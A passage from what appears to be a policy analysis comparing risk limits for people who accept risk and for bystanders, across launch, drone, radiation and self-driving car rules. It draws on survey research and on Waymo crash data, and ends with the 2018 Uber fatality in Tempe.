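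Part 450 deals separately with rare disasters. A failure with a one-in-10-million chance of hurting 500 people adds only 0.00005 expected casualties, half the public allowance, so the operator must also consider what would happen if a failure did occur. The operator can show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas it doesn't control, demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough, or be ready to abort the flight.

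Blowing up a straying vehicle may protect the public below but kill the people on board. SpARC, a committee that advised the FAA on Part 450, calls explosive abort systems "antithetical to human space flight vehicles". Proving reliability isn't a realistic alternative for reentry vehicles, because the FAA's benchmark is 87,000 flights without a failure and the agency had licensed only 54 reentries when SpARC reported.

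SpARC also asked the FAA to consider raising the public risk limits. It pointed out that the limits are based on practice at federal launch ranges more than 15 years ago, that operators must now keep the risk to ships within them, and that the industry has become more important to the economy. The first two are reasons to check the limits, but the third is a weaker reason to expose a particular resident to more danger, unless that resident shares in the gains. The FAA had suggested that the committee consider a yearly risk budget for the whole industry instead, with each mission's limit depending on what the vehicle can do. This would stop the total permitted risk from rising with the number of launches, but the committee's members could not agree on it.

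The limits are still in force, but in November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to how operators show that they have guarded against disasters, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). In December, it moved to exclude launch company personnel from a required assessment of harm from debris, so that the assessment "covers only the general public", in the department's words. If that exclusion extends to the staff of neighbouring companies, they could lose some of the protection that the numerical limits give them.

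People in passing airliners agreed to fly, but not to be exposed to falling rocket parts. Launch operators must keep the probability that dangerous debris hits an aircraft to no more than one in a million. The FAA's *Order JO 1000.45* (2024) gives the usual air traffic standard as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe from each hazard. The launch limit is numerically a thousand times looser, though the measures differ because not every impact destroys an aircraft.

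### Passengers who sign a form

The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) aimed to give the public "an acceptable level of safety" and to make the people on board aware of the risks. According to the FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, the operator must tell each passenger in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers can ask for more information about past accidents.

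Before the flight, the operator must let passengers ask questions aloud. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), each passenger then signs and dates a consent form that names the specific vehicle and states that the passenger understands the risk and is on board voluntarily. But if nobody knows how dangerous the flight is, passengers can't learn that from the form.

The safety record is too short to give a precise estimate of the risk to passengers. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* found that no passenger had died on a commercial human spaceflight mission by May 2025, though a Virgin Galactic test flight in 2014 killed one crew member and injured another. Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted 38 American commercial space operations with people on board from 2018 to 2023. Thirty-eight operations without a death are statistically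 compatible with a risk of death as high as about one in 13 per operation. If the true figure were one in 1,000, a passenger would run a thousand times the risk that the FAA allows for any one member of the public on the ground, which would match Starr's factor, but only by coincidence.

Congress restricted the regulation of passenger safety in 2004 because it wanted a young industry to develop without heavy rules. The restriction was originally to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* and the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page both give the current end date as 1 January 2028. From then on, the FAA may propose rules for the safety of people on board, but none will take effect automatically.

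Even now, the FAA can restrict a design feature or operating practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury, or contributed to an event that posed a high risk of one. The FAA may therefore protect passengers after something has gone wrong, whereas an operator must show in advance that the risk to the public is low enough.

### Who counts as involved with a drone

EU Regulation 2019/947 defines *uninvolved persons* as people who are not participating in a drone operation or are not aware of the operator's instructions and safety precautions. Someone who helps with a flight but has not had a safety briefing therefore counts as uninvolved.

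Under guidance from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a person counts as involved only if they explicitly agree to be part of the operation, even if only by letting the drone fly over them, and receive clear instructions about what to do if it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to decide freely and broadly understand the risk. The operator should ask simple questions to check that they understood the instructions, and an event organiser can't exclude them for refusing to take part.

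EASA gives the example of an operator who wants to film a music festival with a drone. To count the people there as involved, the operator has to ask each of them individually. An announcement over the loudspeakers, a statement on the ticket or an email beforehand is not enough. By that standard, many taxi passengers who accept terms in an app would count as uninvolved.

The American definition depends more on a person's role and location. Under the FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), a small drone's flight counts as over people if it passes over anyone who is not directly participating and is not under a roof or inside a stationary vehicle. The rule created four categories of such flights. The first three depend on how badly the drone could injure someone on the ground, and the fourth on whether it has an airworthiness certificate. In the third category,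 an operator may fly over people on a closed site if those people have been told that a drone may pass overhead. European guidance would also require each person's agreement.

### From deaths on the ground to drone reliability

European operators who want to fly beyond the simplest permitted cases commonly use the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS. For people on the ground, its target is no more than one death per million flight hours. The underlying calculation is:

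deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × area in which a crash kills × people per unit of area

A delivery drone 2.5 metres across might fly at up to 30 metres per second over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. In SORA's model for drones up to three metres across, a crash kills everyone within an area of about 65 square metres. The suburb has 0.002 people per square metre, so each crash would kill an average of 0.13 people. To meet the target, the drone can lose control no more than about once every 130,000 flight hours.

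The operator uses tables graded in roughly tenfold steps. The drone's size and speed and the population density put this flight in ground risk class 6. Unless the airspace is very busy, that leads to the fifth of six assurance levels, which corresponds to about one loss of control per 100,000 flight hours. The operator supports this rate with evidence about the design, maintenance and crew, and doesn't have to fly that many hours to prove it. Higher levels require stronger evidence, and at this level the EU also requires a type certificate, an official approval of the drone's design.

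A parachute that makes a crash about ten times less likely to kill someone can lower the class to 5, which allows about one loss of control per 10,000 hours. Without the parachute, the same drone would be allowed about one per million hours over a dense city district with 20,000 people per square kilometre, and about one per hundred hours over farmland with fewer than five people per square kilometre.

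If only involved people are present, the class for this drone drops to 1. In airspace with almost no other aircraft, SORA then allows about one loss of control in every ten flight hours. The drone is therefore allowed to fail 10,000 times more often than over the suburb. SORA leaves involved people out of the calculation and sets no limit on the risk to them, so 10,000 is not the voluntary-to-involuntary ratio.

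SORA also limits deaths per flight hour rather than each resident's yearly risk. A company that flew 50,000 hours a year over the suburb could kill one resident every 20 years and still meet the target. If 50,000 residents shared that risk equally, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of being killed in a given year.

### American rules for flights beyond the operator's sight

Most commercial drone operators in the United States still need individual permission to fly beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published a proposed replacement for this system, Part 108, in August 2025 (Knobbe, *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, a law firm's summary). The final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and Congress had set a deadline of 7 December (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed the deadline,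 and the rule was still under review on 8 December (Ryan 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

An FAA fact sheet says the proposal would allow flights over people but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and crowded parks. The proposal sorts flights into five categories by population density. According to the law firm Pillsbury, operators could use a simpler permit up to category 3 but would need a certificate for categories 4 and 5.

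The proposal also provides for largely autonomous flight. A *flight coordinator* would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of steering the aircraft, and individual operators would not need a pilot's certificate. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that some commenters objected to losing human intervention as a last safeguard. Drone companies criticised using population density as the only measure of risk. SORA also includes the drone's size and speed, which largely determine how many people a crash would kill.

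Another proposed change would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some areas, so some pilots would have to protect themselves from a technology they aren't using. Pilots could keep the right of way by paying to fit suitable equipment. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. A later GAO report found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid each other.

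### Radiation doses for workers, carers and the public

Radiation protection is a useful comparison because it distinguishes paid workers from people who volunteer for personal reasons. In 2007, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommended limiting workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and to 50 in any one year. (A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for likely harm to the body.) The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year.

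The commission does not apply the public limit to people who knowingly and willingly care for or comfort a patient, such as the partner of someone who has come home after treatment with radioactive iodine. For these carers, it recommends planning for a dose of no more than 5 millisieverts per episode. The public limit still applies to casual visitors and to young children, partly because young children can't agree to the exposure and partly because they are more sensitive to radiation.

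These figures limit planned doses, not failures. They can still help to show how much more risk regulators allow for people who accept it.

### What explains the gaps

| Rule | People who accept more risk | General public | Ratio | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US launches, individual | Neighbouring workers: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | Chance of death or serious injury per launch |
| US launches, collective | Neighbouring workers: 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 | Expected casualties per launch |
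| US launches, passengers | No numerical limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | None | Chance of death or serious injury per launch |
| Drones under SORA | Involved people: no limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | None | Expected deaths per flight hour |
| Radiation, workers | 20 millisieverts | 1 millisievert | 20 | Dose per year |
| Radiation, carers | 5 millisieverts | 1 millisievert | 5 | Dose per episode for carers, per year for the public |

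The ratios can't be averaged because their units differ and two of the regimes have no number for one of the groups. The reasons for the gaps also differ.

Consent explains little of the gap for neighbouring launch workers. They chose to work at a spaceport, but they can't refuse the risk from another company's launch without leaving their posts. They are paid, and their employers can train them and tell them when to take shelter. There are also few of them, so a high individual limit adds fewer expected casualties than it would for a larger group. If the group is large, the collective limit removes most of the difference.

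Space passengers' consent makes the missing limit easier to defend, but it isn't why Congress left the limit out. The 2028 end date makes sense only if the purpose was to give the industry time to grow, since passengers will be no less willing then than they are now. The small number of passengers may have made Congress more comfortable with the arrangement, though it doesn't reduce the risk to each passenger.

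Consent matters most in the European drone rules, where a person can become involved without being paid, by agreeing to be flown over and receiving instructions that help them get out of the way. The gap between the rules for participants and those for the uninvolved public therefore reflects some training as well as choice.

Radiation workers are paid, trained and usually monitored for dose, so their ratio of 20 can't be attributed to consent alone. Carers are unpaid and have little training, so their ratio of five comes closest in the table to showing the effect of consent. It is still an imperfect measure, because carers also benefit from being with someone they love, and a carer who went through two episodes in a year could receive ten times the public limit. A taxi passenger is more like a carer than a radiation worker, so the ratio of 20 is a poor precedent for a passenger's limit.

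## What people say they would accept from self-driving cars

Researchers can ask people about the same self-driving car and change only who faces the risk, but few have done so. Most have asked how much safer a self-driving car must be than a human driver, and the best-known answer is four to five times as safe. Because that figure compares self-driving cars with human drivers, it would justify a lower limit on risk to pedestrians only if people wanted a bigger safety margin when walking than when riding.

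### Four to five times as safe

The figure comes from surveys in China and South Korea. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports four studies. In the first, interviewers approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and randomly assigned them to answer questions about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. After the researchers removed careless responses, the human-driving group had 272 Koreans and 239 Chinese, and the self-driving group had 277 Koreans and 260 Chinese.

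Everyone first read about road deaths and injuries. The self-driving group also read a description of the vehicles and learned that these would provide everyday transport in the future. Participants then rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The death rates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million. Liu and colleagues counted the two more favourable answers as acceptance and fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each rate. The Korean curves for deaths were

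human driving: share accepting = −0.121 × ln(death rate) − 0.891

self-driving: share accepting = −0.096 × ln(death rate) − 0.752

where ln is the natural logarithm. To find the rate that half of the participants would accept, set the share to 0.5 and solve. For human driving, ln(death rate) comes to −(0.5 + 0.891) ÷ 0.121, or about −11.5, which is 1.0 death per 100,000 people a year. For self-driving, the same steps give 2.2 deaths per million. The first rate is about 4.6 times the second, so self-driving would have to be about 4.6 times as safe to win over the same share of Koreans. In China the ratio at 50 per cent acceptance was 4.3.

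The ratio rises with the share of people who have to agree. In Korea it rose from 3.0 at 30 per cent acceptance to 8.7 at 80 per cent, and in China from 3.3 to 6.4. The averages were 5.5 in Korea and 4.7 in China, which the researchers round to "4–5 times". For injuries, the averages were lower, at 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China.

A modest difference in acceptance can produce a large ratio between the risks people appear to tolerate from human drivers and from self-driving cars. At one death per 100,000, half of the Koreans accepted human driving and, on the fitted curve, about 35 per cent accepted self-driving. Making self-driving ten times safer would raise acceptance by only 22 percentage points, so closing the 15-point gap takes a more than fourfold improvement in safety. If people hardly distinguish one in 100,000 from one in a million, even a mild dislike of self-driving cars will look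 like a demand for much safer ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many people struggle with very small numbers.

The death rates that participants said they would accept are even harder to use as limits. South Korea had 8.5 road deaths per 100,000 people, about eight times the rate that half of the participants would accept from human drivers. Liu and colleagues explain that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need vehicles.

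Participants in this study were judging deaths throughout society, and the victims could have been drivers, passengers or pedestrians. They were asked to imagine a future in which self-driving vehicles carry nearly everyone, so most people would be both users and bystanders. If people want cars to be four or five times safer for passengers and pedestrians alike, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk stays the same as with human drivers.

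### Trust and the taxi passenger

In the other three studies, participants imagined being a taxi passenger. Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students that they would be taken to their destination by either a human driver or a self-driving car, with "the average safety performance of all human drivers". The students rated how acceptable the risk was from 1 to 10. The Chinese average was 5.44 for the human driver and 4.71 for the self-driving car. The Korean averages were 4.57 and 4.01.

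The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Lower trust in the self-driving car accounted for 0.48 of the 0.73-point difference in acceptance in China, and 0.22 of the 0.56-point difference in Korea. Students also felt much more fear and dread about the self-driving car. Those feelings explained most of the Korean students' reluctance to ride in it, but not their lower acceptance of the risk.

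The trust question asked how much they trusted the car's driving performance, just after the researchers had told them what that performance was. A low score may simply mean that they didn't believe it. Someone who suspects that a supposedly average car is really four times worse will ask for a car that is supposedly four times better, without holding it to a stricter standard at all. A pedestrian can have the same suspicion, but it should fade if the cars build up a good record. (The students rated trust and acceptance in the same sitting, so it is also possible that disliking the risk lowered their trust.)

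In the last study, 120 Koreans considered a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. Liu and colleagues compared their answers with those of the Koreans who had earlier considered a human-driven taxi. The two groups accepted the risk almost equally, at 4.61 and 4.62, and their levels of trust were very close. Willingness to ride was slightly lower for the self-driving taxi, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fear and dread were still clearly higher for the self-driving taxi.

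This supports the claim that a large enough safety advantage can offset distrust, but it is weak evidence that the advantage must be fivefold. The researchers tested only equal safety and five times the safety, so a taxi three times as safe might have done just as well. They also asked only about the person who ordered the ride, so their results don't show how safe the taxi would have to be for someone crossing in front of it to accept it.

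Liu and colleagues sketch a version of HSE's three regions for self-driving cars. Cars no safer than human drivers would be unacceptable, those four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and those dozens or hundreds of times as safe would be broadly acceptable. They warn against applying the scheme directly in regulation. It has one scale for all road users, so it provides no basis for treating pedestrians differently from passengers.

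### People who think they drive better than average

In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, the psychologist Azim Shariff asked what would happen if an autonomous car killed a four-year-old in the back of her mother's car. That child would be a bystander, but the surveys in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021; not the 1978 study with the same title) were about riding in self-driving cars or buying them.

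In the first survey, 1,745 Americans gave the minimum level of safety they would require for a ride, either in a self-driving car or with a human driver from a ride-sharing company. They also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that avoided a tenth of the average driver's accidents. People who thought they drove more safely also demanded more of the car. (A car that is four to five times as safe avoids 75 to 80 per cent of accidents.)

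The second survey, of 896 Americans, used rankings of drivers instead. Half the respondents placed themselves above at least 76 per cent of American drivers. Respondents read an explanation of safety as a percentage reduction in the chance of dying, but then had to say how many drivers the car must outperform. A car that is safer than 90 per cent of drivers does not necessarily have a tenth of their accidents, so the answers can't be converted into a tolerated failure rate.

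Shariff and colleagues then tested whether correcting people's opinion of their own driving would make them less demanding. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants ranked themselves at about the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also required less safety from a human driver, but hardly less from a self-driving car. Overconfidence therefore predicts how demanding people are, but may not cause it. The researchers also point to *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person.

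Overconfidence in their own driving should make people stricter about driverless taxis as riders than as pedestrians. A taxi they ride in replaces their own driving, which they believe is excellent, while a taxi they encounter on foot replaces a stranger's driving, which they probably think is worse. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, cite a related finding by Agarwal and De Freitas that consumers prefer less automation for themselves than for others because of how well they think they drive.

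### The same people as passengers and pedestrians

Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 925 people in the United Kingdom to rate risks from both positions. Respondents imagined heavy traffic and scored the danger to their own life or health from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). After weighting the sample to match the population's balance of men and women, the averages were:

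| Respondent's role | Human-driven cars | Autonomous cars |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 2.90 | 3.18 |
| Pedestrian | 3.52 | 3.20 |

Respondents thought automation made riding in a car more dangerous and walking less dangerous. The difference came from how they rated human drivers, who seemed much more dangerous to pedestrians than to passengers. They rated the autonomous car almost equally dangerous to both.

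Men rated autonomous cars 0.57 points safer than human-driven ones when they imagined being pedestrians, but saw almost no difference when they imagined being passengers. Women saw little difference as pedestrians, but rated autonomous cars 0.48 points riskier as passengers. The safety benefit in the average pedestrian rating therefore comes mostly from men.

These scores measure perceived risk, and a respondent could consider the risk to pedestrians low and still want a stricter limit on it. One result hints at this: each extra point of perceived risk to pedestrians roughly doubled the odds that a respondent opposed autonomous cars outright rather than being uncertain, while perceived risk to passengers did not significantly predict outright opposition. But only about 3 per cent of respondents were opposed outright, so the estimate is based on very few people.

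*Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in British Columbia that tested whether people rate encounters between cars and pedestrians differently when they believe the car is self-driving. Participants watched eight short videos of these encounters at crosswalks in Vancouver. Humans were presumably driving all the cars, but the researchers described a random half of them as self-driving. They analysed answers from 1,091 people who appeared to believe the labels. Different participants saw the same video with different labels, so any consistent difference in their ratings had to come from the label.

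On average, people rated the cars they thought were self-driving slightly more harshly. Such a car would have to leave the pedestrian an extra 0.4 seconds to be rated equally comfortable, and about 0.1 seconds to be rated equally safe. But 41 per cent of people were biased against self-driving cars and 34 per cent were biased in their favour. For 85 per cent of the population to be equally comfortable, the car would have to leave an extra 3.7 seconds. As in Korea, the required margin grows quickly with the share of people a regulator wants to satisfy. The participants judged someone else's crossing, not a ride in the car, so the experiment can't show whether passengers would have been more lenient.

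Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2023) found in *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles*, a report to the regional transport authority, that large majorities wanted self-driving cars to be clearly identified, to have a human "driver" on board and to stay out of areas with many pedestrians, such as those near schools. A regulator could meet all these demands without lowering the failure rate it tolerates, although keeping the cars away from schools would reduce children's exposure to them.

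Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed Pittsburgh's 2021 survey of more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists. Car owners who were extremely familiar with the technology rated the safety of autonomous vehicles 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who weren't familiar with it at all. People who already liked the technology may have been more inclined to learn about it, so teaching sceptics about the cars won't necessarily change their minds. The analysis also doesn't report how the same people would rate the cars' safety as passengers.

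### Who should die in an unavoidable crash

People's answers depend much more on their role when the car will kill someone whatever it does. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) showed 325 participants sketches of an autonomous car that could not stop in time. It could hit an obstacle and kill its one passenger, or continue and kill one, two, five or ten pedestrians. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to answer as the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

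Participants in the pedestrian's role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger's role were the least willing. Observers fell between them but were closer to the pedestrians. When five or more pedestrians were in danger, the observers and pedestrians no longer differed significantly, and an overwhelming majority of both groups would sacrifice the passenger.

Two earlier studies suggest the same. Kallioinen and colleagues put 184 people into such scenes in virtual reality for *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. According to Mayer and colleagues, the results suggested that pedestrians preferred to sacrifice the passenger to protect themselves, but passengers and pedestrians agreed on saving the larger number. They also describe an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which most participants would sacrifice the passenger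 to save a pedestrian, even when they imagined being the passenger. Germany's official ethics guidelines similarly state that a car must not sacrifice people who did not create the risk in order to save those who did.

This is some evidence that people give bystanders priority, and self-interest can't explain why observers and people imagining themselves as the passenger do so. But the priority seems limited. Mayer and colleagues also varied the number of passengers, and found that most people in every role would sacrifice their own life to save several others. Most participants in the pedestrian's role therefore can't have considered one pedestrian's death worse than the deaths of many passengers.

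The experiments don't give a precise weight for a pedestrian's death, and they concern a crash that is already certain. Someone could want the car to spare the pedestrian in such a crash and still accept the same crash rate for both groups.

### Opinion where robotaxis operate

*America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of how comfortable people would feel as riders and as bystanders, a national survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. About 24.7 per cent would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, 24.5 per cent driving alongside one, and 22.0 per cent walking or cycling near one. People were therefore slightly less comfortable as pedestrians or cyclists than as riders, but almost equally comfortable as drivers of other cars, who are also bystanders.

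The Korean curve gives a rough idea of what 2.7 points might mean as a difference in risk. If comfort depended on the death rate in the same way that acceptance of self-driving did in Korea, the ratio would be

e^(0.027 ÷ 0.096) ≈ 1.3

The Chinese curve gives about 1.5. Applying either curve to Americans' feelings of comfort is a stretch, so these numbers show only roughly how large the difference is. The published percentages also group together everyone who did not feel comfortable, so the comparison would miss it if many people were mildly uneasy about riding in the cars but terrified of walking near them.

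On this evidence, people demand little or no extra safety from self-driving cars when they are bystanders rather than riders. British respondents saw about the same danger in both roles, Americans were only slightly less comfortable on foot, and respondents most clearly put pedestrians first in dilemmas where somebody had to die. None of these researchers asked people to set a tolerated failure rate for each role, so they could have missed a larger difference. Still, the answers don't suggest a tenfold difference, let alone Starr's thousandfold one.

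People may care more about having a say. Three in four Americans in the 2026 survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Those who had ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely to agree as those who hadn't, even though they were about three times as likely to feel comfortable walking or cycling near one.

Polls in individual cities rarely distinguish riders from bystanders. In San Francisco, *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), by the advocacy group GrowSF, reports that support for autonomous vehicles rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 67 per cent, while opposition fell from 51 to 29 per cent. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) adds that strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 per cent. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported by Mass Transit, 42 per cent considered the cars a good thing, 18 per cent had a negative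 view and 39 per cent had mixed feelings. Much of the support GrowSF reports may therefore be lukewarm.

Residents of other cities are more doubtful. FOX 4's *Poll* reports a survey by a campaign group, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, in which 36 per cent of people polled in Austin, 25 per cent in Dallas and 22 per cent in Houston considered autonomous vehicles safe. At least 80 per cent wanted companies to report every collision to the government.

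Public support doesn't seem to depend on the cars being four or five times as safe as human drivers. Streetsblog SF (2026) cites insurance-institute research that puts Waymo's crash rate 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix (about four times as safe) but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco (about one and a half times as safe). Two-thirds of San Franciscans still supported the cars.

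A citywide poll that shows majority support could also poorly reflect the views of residents who bear the risk of self-driving taxis but don't ride in them. In the national survey, 12.6 per cent of people in the highest-income households had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.4 per cent in the lowest-income ones.

### From answers to behaviour

Shariff and colleagues warn that consumers may not act on the thresholds they give in a survey. In Los Angeles County, for example, 28 per cent of residents had used a human-driven service like Uber or Lyft in the past year, but only 12 per cent considered such services safe from accidents, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026). Even if everyone in that 12 per cent was a customer, more than half of the customers had used a service they did not consider safe from accidents.

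In the same survey, 9 per cent of residents considered autonomous taxis safe from accidents, compared with 12 per cent for human-driven services, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five per cent had used an autonomous taxi. Riders may also choose driverless taxis for reasons other than crash safety. About 23 per cent of residents thought autonomous vehicles were safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 per cent for services with a driver, and women accounted for nearly all of that difference.

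Experience may also change people's answers. In the national survey, 72 per cent of people who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of those who hadn't. Some of that gap must come from nervous people avoiding the cars. To measure the effect of riding itself, researchers would have to offer rides at random and question people before and after.

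Virtual reality makes a hypothetical crash more vivid, and *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* suggests that this could make people's judgements more useful to engineers. But participants aren't at risk, so their judgements can't show what they would tolerate year after year.

Pedestrians' answers are harder to check than riders'. Researchers can watch whether people cross in front of self-driving cars, but a pedestrian who does so shows confidence that the car will stop, and may still object to a company running cars that occasionally don't. Many people say they would cross. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey of 493 people in Australia by Zhao and colleagues, in which respondents said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of autonomous vehicles than human-driven ones. About one in five Americans said the same in 2026.

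Passengers who think self-driving taxis fail too often can stop booking them, and the company will notice the lost fares. Pedestrians who don't use the taxis can't put that pressure on the company. In San Francisco, some critics put traffic cones on the cars' hoods to stop them from moving.

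## Self-driving cars on the road and the people outside them

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, is the only one that publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes on surface streets with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

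| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The ranges depend only on the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater.

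Company researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. They found that Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers did, and that none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

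### How good the evidence is for each group

Independent researchers have had less mileage to study. In *Rise of the machines* (not the Los Angeles survey with the same title), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. They read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers. But only one of its 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, so its rate of pedestrian crashes could be anywhere from 97 per cent lower than that of human drivers to 69 per cent higher. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than expected, but that result is just as uncertain.

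The size of the benefit also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have 0.34 injury crashes involving a pedestrian per million miles, while the police records used by Teoh and colleagues give 0.08 pedestrian crashes of any severity. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over whole urban areas, including suburbs. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but at the unadjusted police-record rates, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes would still be about 70 per cent fewer, a statistically significant difference. Its nine cyclist crashes would be only about a third fewer, which could be due to chance. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer is therefore strong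 for pedestrians but weaker for cyclists.

Waymo publishes no separate injury count for people in other vehicles, but its airbag figures allow a rough comparison. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself happened 0.05 times per million miles, 95 per cent below the human benchmark of 1.06. Subtracting these from the crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle leaves those that set one off only in another vehicle. That rate was 0.24 for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers, a reduction of 56 per cent. People in other cars therefore seem to have benefited much less than people in the taxi. This isn't necessarily a fault in Waymo's driving, because when a speeding driver hits the back of a stopped taxi, the speeding driver's airbag is the most likely to go off.

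Many of the taxis that crash are empty, which reduces injuries without making anyone outside safer. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about 52 per cent of driverless crashes across all American operators involved an empty car, and that empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in injury severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. The pedestrian comparison avoids this problem, since a pedestrian can be hurt whether or not the taxi has a passenger.

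Crashes involving empty taxis also give some idea of how often people outside get hurt. In a sample of 167 driverless taxi crashes, someone was injured in 14 per cent of those with an empty taxi and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one. Everyone injured in the empty-taxi crashes was a bystander. If bystanders were hurt equally often when the taxi was occupied, then in about two-thirds of the occupied-taxi crashes that caused injuries, only people inside the taxi were hurt. That is a big assumption, because taxis with passengers may run on different routes and at different times.

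This evidence doesn't show who is more likely to die. Human drivers in the institute's data had one fatal crash every 45 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have had a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

Its figures also exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stops abruptly and a cyclist swerves into a van, the cyclist's injury doesn't count. Police records likewise leave out human-driven cars that weren't touched. Companies write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang had a language model read these descriptions, and in the 26 crashes where the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, the model recognised this in only seven.

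### Tempe, San Francisco and Key Largo

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

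The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It waited a second before acting, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car was driving itself. The employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to intervene, was looking down at a phone. The delay was a design choice that shifted risk from people in the car and behind it, who face most of the danger from false alarms, to people in front, who are endangered by late braking.

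The employee had accepted the job, and Arizona's governor had welcomed the testing, but Herzberg had not consented to it. The NTSB nevertheless listed her crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor, along with Uber's poor safety management and the state's weak oversight. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, which settled privately with Herzberg's family. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

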